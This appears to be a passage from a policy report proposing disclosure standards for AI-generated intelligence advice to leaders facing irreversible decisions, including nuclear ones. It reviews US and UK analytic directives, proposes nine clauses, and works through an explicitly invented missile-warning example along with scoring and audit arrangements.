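A president who sets a threshold before a crisis still has to compare it with a probability that someone else supplies. Written rules can specify what information must come with that probability. American and British intelligence agencies have had such rules for years, but they wrote most of them for human analysts.

### The American rules

The main American rule for intelligence analysis is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and informed by all available sources, and to meet nine "tradecraft standards". Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate intelligence from assumptions, assess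 plausible alternatives and explain why a judgement has changed. The remaining standards cover relevance to the reader, clear argument, accuracy and the use of charts. To avoid confusing readers, analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

Most of this would suit AI advice, but the directive does not mention AI, and its later amendments concern an ombudsman for analysts and annual training. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included it in July 2026. The Belfer Center (2024) at Harvard called for an update to clarify who owns an analysis that AI helped to produce. The directive's treatment of confidence also needs attention, because it lets analysts base their confidence partly on their understanding of the topic. A colleague can test that understanding by questioning the analyst, but a language model's stated confidence may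 depend on little more than the wording of the prompt.

Under ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), staff remain accountable for conclusions they draw with AI's help and must be able to challenge or reject its recommendations. Agencies must audit their AI systems and list every model in a registry. They must also tell recipients when AI produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. With such a label, the commanders preparing to intercept the Chinese ship might have examined the report sooner. But the directive binds intelligence agencies and may not cover every analyst in a military command. It also exempts free public chatbots from nearly all its rules if officials use them lawfully and on the same terms as everyone else.

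The directive requires agencies to manage AI risks under President Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum 25. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance". The new memorandum doesn't mention Directive 505, so it is unclear which of the directive's duties survive. Officials had 90 days, until September, to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and 120 days, until October, to submit standard testing methods.

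In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, notes that the memorandum brings testing inside the government and makes commanders and agency heads accountable. He adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. This definition suits equipment such as radios better than forecasting systems, because a system could run without failure and still give badly calibrated probabilities.

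### The British standards and the CETaS proposals

The UK's Common Analytical Standards require analysis to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an office created after the Butler Review, is responsible for them. Hughes and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), point out that AI can bring these qualities into conflict. Refusing to use AI can make analysis less comprehensive. But if analysts use a system nobody can inspect, their work is harder to audit, and if they check its output by hand, they may lose the time it saved.

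"AI and Strategic Decision-Making" (April 2024) recommended that the British government agree minimum technical standards for AI systems and create a process for accrediting them, because it had neither at the time. Each organisation would then approve a system for its own problem. The paper also recommended standard terms for AI's limitations and guidance on when an assessment should mention AI. Leaders would get a plain assessment with technical detail available on request, basic training, and the offer of a short expert briefing just before any major decision that depended on AI.

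The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the work, so the recommendations reached the right people, but this does not show that officials carried them out. The United States has since imposed at least one comparable duty, the labelling rule in Directive 505.

One CETaS idea is for analysts to reduce a system's technical measurements to two, its accuracy and its past consistency, and combine them into a single "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would help them choose the words that the leader reads. A single rating is easy to absorb, but it can't show whether a system is inaccurate or has merely never faced this kind of question. More testing may solve the problem of inaccuracy, but the lack of experience may be impossible to fix before the decision.

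### Proposals on nuclear command

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have made similar statements.

The statement with China would allow a president to launch because an AI system reported an attack, since the president would still control the decision. American policy is broader and also covers the warning, because in May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions.

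States have not agreed on what these promises require in practice. The Arms Control Association found no shared definitions and no active talks between the major nuclear powers on applying the principle. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) also found that states lack a common definition of human control. Russia opposes using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because it has no clear legal meaning. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the political principle into operational safeguards.

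In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) proposes that AI used for early warning stay physically disconnected from launch authority, that AI not select nuclear targets, and that governments report to an international group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear command. Physical disconnection would stop software from launching missiles by itself, but it would not help a president who believes a false warning.

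NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* addresses that gap more directly. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, doubts that human control means much when leaders depend on AI-generated assessments. It wants every nuclear power to conduct new fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how to prevent accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such a review could cover every step between a sensor and the president, including the software that summarises the warning.

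A numerical limit would be clearer than a pledge. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. But nobody could confirm from a country's accident record that it met the limit. By the rule of three, showing that the chance is below 1 in a million a year would take about three million years without an accident. Engineers would have to calculate the risk instead, and an error in that calculation could easily be larger than the limit.

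Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) gives reasons to be fairly hopeful about agreements. Governments readily disavow the idea of letting AI make nuclear launch decisions, though they have not formally committed to renouncing it. Armed forces also adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years. Meanwhile, any government can improve the advice its own leader receives without waiting for a treaty.

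### Nine clauses

No government has adopted the standard below. It is a synthesis of the existing rules with the failures and experiments already described, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It would apply to any AI advice that could lead to an irreversible decision. Each output would give:

1. The question exactly as someone put it to the AI, with any list of options the AI had to choose from. Touchent's experiment showed how much one added sentence can change a model's advice. Leaders should also be able to see whether the question mentioned their hopes. The evidence that wording changes answers is strong, but nobody has shown that leaders decide better when they can read the question.

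2. The likelihood, as a rounded number for a defined event by a stated date. A phrase such as "a serious possibility" can hide disagreement, and nobody can score a forecast that has no deadline. American analysts would have to add one of Directive 203's standard phrases. The weak point is the people producing the numbers. In Friedman and colleagues' experiment, officials estimated less accurately in percentages than in words, so analysts need practice, and staff should correct an AI's figure for its past errors.

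3. Analytic confidence, with the evidence that would change the likelihood, by how much and how soon. Directive 203 already asks for indicators that would alter a judgement, but not for the size of the change, which a leader needs in order to decide whether waiting is worthwhile. Staff should find it by adding or removing evidence and asking the AI again, since asking the AI directly seems to work badly. Nobody has tested how well leaders would use the information.

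4. The sources, grouped by origin. Curveball's hundred reports would count as one source, and five AI systems reading the same images would count as five readings of one source. This clause has some of the best evidence, because both the Iraq case and the experiment with copied news reports show how easily repetition passes for confirmation. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* describes an American standard for citing AI-generated reports. A correct citation to an AI still doesn't reveal where the AI found the claim.

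5. The system's record on the most similar questions that staff can score, with the number of forecasts, the dates, the version of the model, and how those questions differ from this one. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse over time as new data drifted away from the training data. The White House memorandum would help here, because it forbids companies to make material changes to a system without the government's knowledge and approval, and an unannounced update can make an old record worthless. On many questions that reach leaders, the honest entry will be "none".

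6. The base rate, which staff should write down before any warning arrives, and the likelihood that would follow from a plausible higher or lower rate. Bayes' rule makes the case for this clause, so the reasoning is secure. The rate itself usually isn't, especially for wars between major powers.

7. The strongest contrary case, from someone who did not write the assessment. It should stand beside the likelihood and not further down, where the doubts about Curveball ended up. It should not include a probability, because it isn't a forecast. Evidence for this clause is mixed, both for AI critics and for AI devil's advocates.

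8. What the AI did, what named people checked, and what nobody checked. Spelling corrections don't belong here. A reasonable test is whether the judgement would change without the AI's contribution. Staff should also report failed checks. The studies of British officials and Israeli military personnel suggest that knowing about the AI affects people, but not that it improves their decisions.

9. Which options the leader could later reverse, and what waiting could cost. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of options that leave things out, so staff should add options that the AI did not list. The economic argument for keeping choices open is sound, but there is little evidence about how leaders respond to such a list.

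The standard leaves out the AI's own recommendation, because the leader has to judge how bad each mistake would be.

### The fuelling warning on one page

The table applies the nine clauses to the earlier warning about missile fuelling. The details about staff and equipment are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Clause | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | "Do this week's images show preparations for an attack?" The AI could answer only "warning" or "no warning". |
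| Likelihood | About 4% that the rival is preparing an attack this week |
| Confidence | Low. A separate system with the same error rates could report tomorrow. A warning from it would raise the figure to 67%, and no warning would lower it to 0.5%. |
| Sources | One AI system reading images from one satellite. No independent confirmation. |
| Record | About one false alarm a year. All its tests took place in peacetime, and it has never faced a real attack. |
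| Base rate | Real preparations in 1 week in 1,000, a figure staff set in January. At 1 in 100, the likelihood would be 31%. At 1 in 10,000, it would be 0.4%. |
| Contrary case | A rival preparing an attack would try to make it look like a drill. |
| AI and people | The AI flagged the images. An officer confirmed their date and recalculated the likelihood. Nobody knows why the crews are fuelling. |
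| Options | Reversible: redirect a second satellite, cancel leave, telephone the rival. Partly reversible: disperse forces, which the rival may see. Irreversible: strike. If the warning is true, waiting risks the forces still at their bases. |

The entry on confidence is the most useful for deciding what to do tonight. After the first warning, an independent second system has only about a 6% chance of also warning. In the other 94% of cases, waiting a day would cut the estimate from 4.3% to 0.5%. That is a good reason to use the second system at once and not to do anything irreversible yet.

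The base rate also deserves a leader's attention. A minister who believes the current crisis has raised it to 1 in 100 would put the chance of an attack at 31%. In the earlier example, that is enough to justify mobilising the army, while 4.3% is not. Ministers could argue about the AI's accuracy when they actually disagree about how often rivals attack in weeks like this one, a question the AI's sensor readings can't settle.

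### Overload and delay

An official told Hughes and colleagues that a report which requires any skill or interpretation from its reader "has gone wrong". The concern is reasonable, since Britain's Covid-19 inquiry heard that Boris Johnson had struggled with key terms, statistics and graphs as prime minister. If every paper prepared with any help from AI carried nine entries, ministers would soon skip all of them.

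Using the form only for advice that could lead to an irreversible decision removes most of the work it creates. Splitting it into layers can remove more, with the likelihood, confidence and options on the top layer and the rest below for advisers. But agencies lost the doubts about Curveball through this kind of shortening, so the top layer should also always state how many independent sources there are and what nobody has checked. For the fuelling warning, that adds about a dozen words.

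Delay is a more serious objection. Analysis that arrives too late is useless, as The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* argues. Some officials also think caution about AI is itself a danger. In *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes CIA Director John Ratcliffe: "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech."

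Filling in the form need not delay a warning. Staff can prepare the question, the record, the base rate and most of the options months in advance. Software could fill in some of the rest within seconds. Agahi describes AI that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or recognise readings from a faulty sensor. Any remaining entry can read "not checked", which takes a moment to write and is important for the president to know. A warning with five such entries should still go to the president immediately.

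If missiles were already in flight, a president would have time to consider little more than the likelihood and the number of independent sensors behind it. The standard is more useful in the days before a launch, and in cases like the Chinese ship, where someone could have read the manifest while the planners worked.

### Ritual compliance

Staff can fill in a form without doing the work. The Cipher Brief criticizes Directive 203 for putting relevance to the decision-maker fifth among nine standards, on the sixth of eight pages, because readers may conclude that it hardly matters. Staff may likewise treat important clauses in a nine-clause form as minor. AI makes it easier to skip the work, because a language model can produce a plausible contrary case in seconds, along with a list of checks that nobody carried out.

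Putting names on the forms helps, since an officer is less likely to invent a check that a colleague can ask about. Random audits help more. If an office puts false entries on 50 forms in a year, and an auditor repeats the checks on one form in 20, chosen at random, the auditor has about a 92% chance of picking at least one of the false ones. Auditors could also slip a withdrawn report into a practice exercise and see whether the entry on sources reveals that it was withdrawn. This would test for the failure that let a known fabricator's claims back into finished intelligence in 2002.

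An agency should drop any clause that never changes anything. For example, if several hundred forms have included the contrary case and it has not altered a likelihood, prompted a check or changed a decision, it is probably a formality, and its space could go to another entry.

### Leaders who ask a chatbot themselves

These requirements would not stop a president from consulting an AI directly. Directive 505 does not bind the president, and a staff form would not have kept President Trump from consulting Grok about Venezuela.

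Governments could instead offer leaders an official chatbot that is as quick as the public ones. When someone asked about using force, it would give a short answer followed by the nine entries, most of them blank. For example, it might put a raid's chance of success at 70%, and add that it had no record on similar questions, that nobody had checked its sources, and that its answer used no classified intelligence. It would save the exchange and send a copy to the national security staff, who could correct a bad answer within hours.

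A leader who dislikes the copying will go back to the public version. The next best protection is for an aide to write down the question and answer the same day and ask analysts to fill in the form. This requires no extra work from the leader and preserves the forecast for scoring, but it works only if the aide knows the conversation took place.

### Who keeps the record

Neither the company that sells a system nor the office that uses it should score its forecasts, because both benefit from a good score. The United States already has much of what independent scoring would require. Under Directive 203, every agency reviews its own products and reports on them each year, while ODNI runs a wider review and sends findings to Congress. Reviewers judge whether analysis met the standards, one of which is accuracy, but the directive doesn't require them to save forecasts and compare them with what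 happened. Adding that requirement would be a modest change, and the model registry in Directive 505 could hold a separate score for each version of a system.

In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment could do the same as part of the accreditation scheme that Hughes and colleagues proposed. The Pentagon would need its own scorer for commands outside the intelligence agencies, and its inspector general would be a sensible choice.

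Scorers should receive each forecast before anyone knows the outcome, along with a written rule for deciding whether the event happened. They should keep both the AI's original figure and the one that staff sent to the leader. If the AI estimated a 30% chance of a border clash, staff raised it to 50% and no clash occurred, the AI's Brier score for that forecast is 0.09 and the staff's is 0.25. A single case proves nothing, but several hundred would show whether staff were making the AI's estimates more or less accurate.

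If a leader's response to a warning makes it impossible to learn whether the warning was true, the scorer should record the warning as unscorable. The scorer should also publish the number of unscorable forecasts with the score, because a system with 300 good forecasts about troop movements and eight unscorable warnings of war has a track record only on troop movements.

Agencies should also keep the prompts and the AI's answers at least until the deadline has passed and someone has scored the forecast. For a forecast about whether a rival will build a bomb within ten years, that could mean keeping them for ten years or more. MeriTalk notes that agencies often keep their own reports permanently but may keep outside material for different periods.
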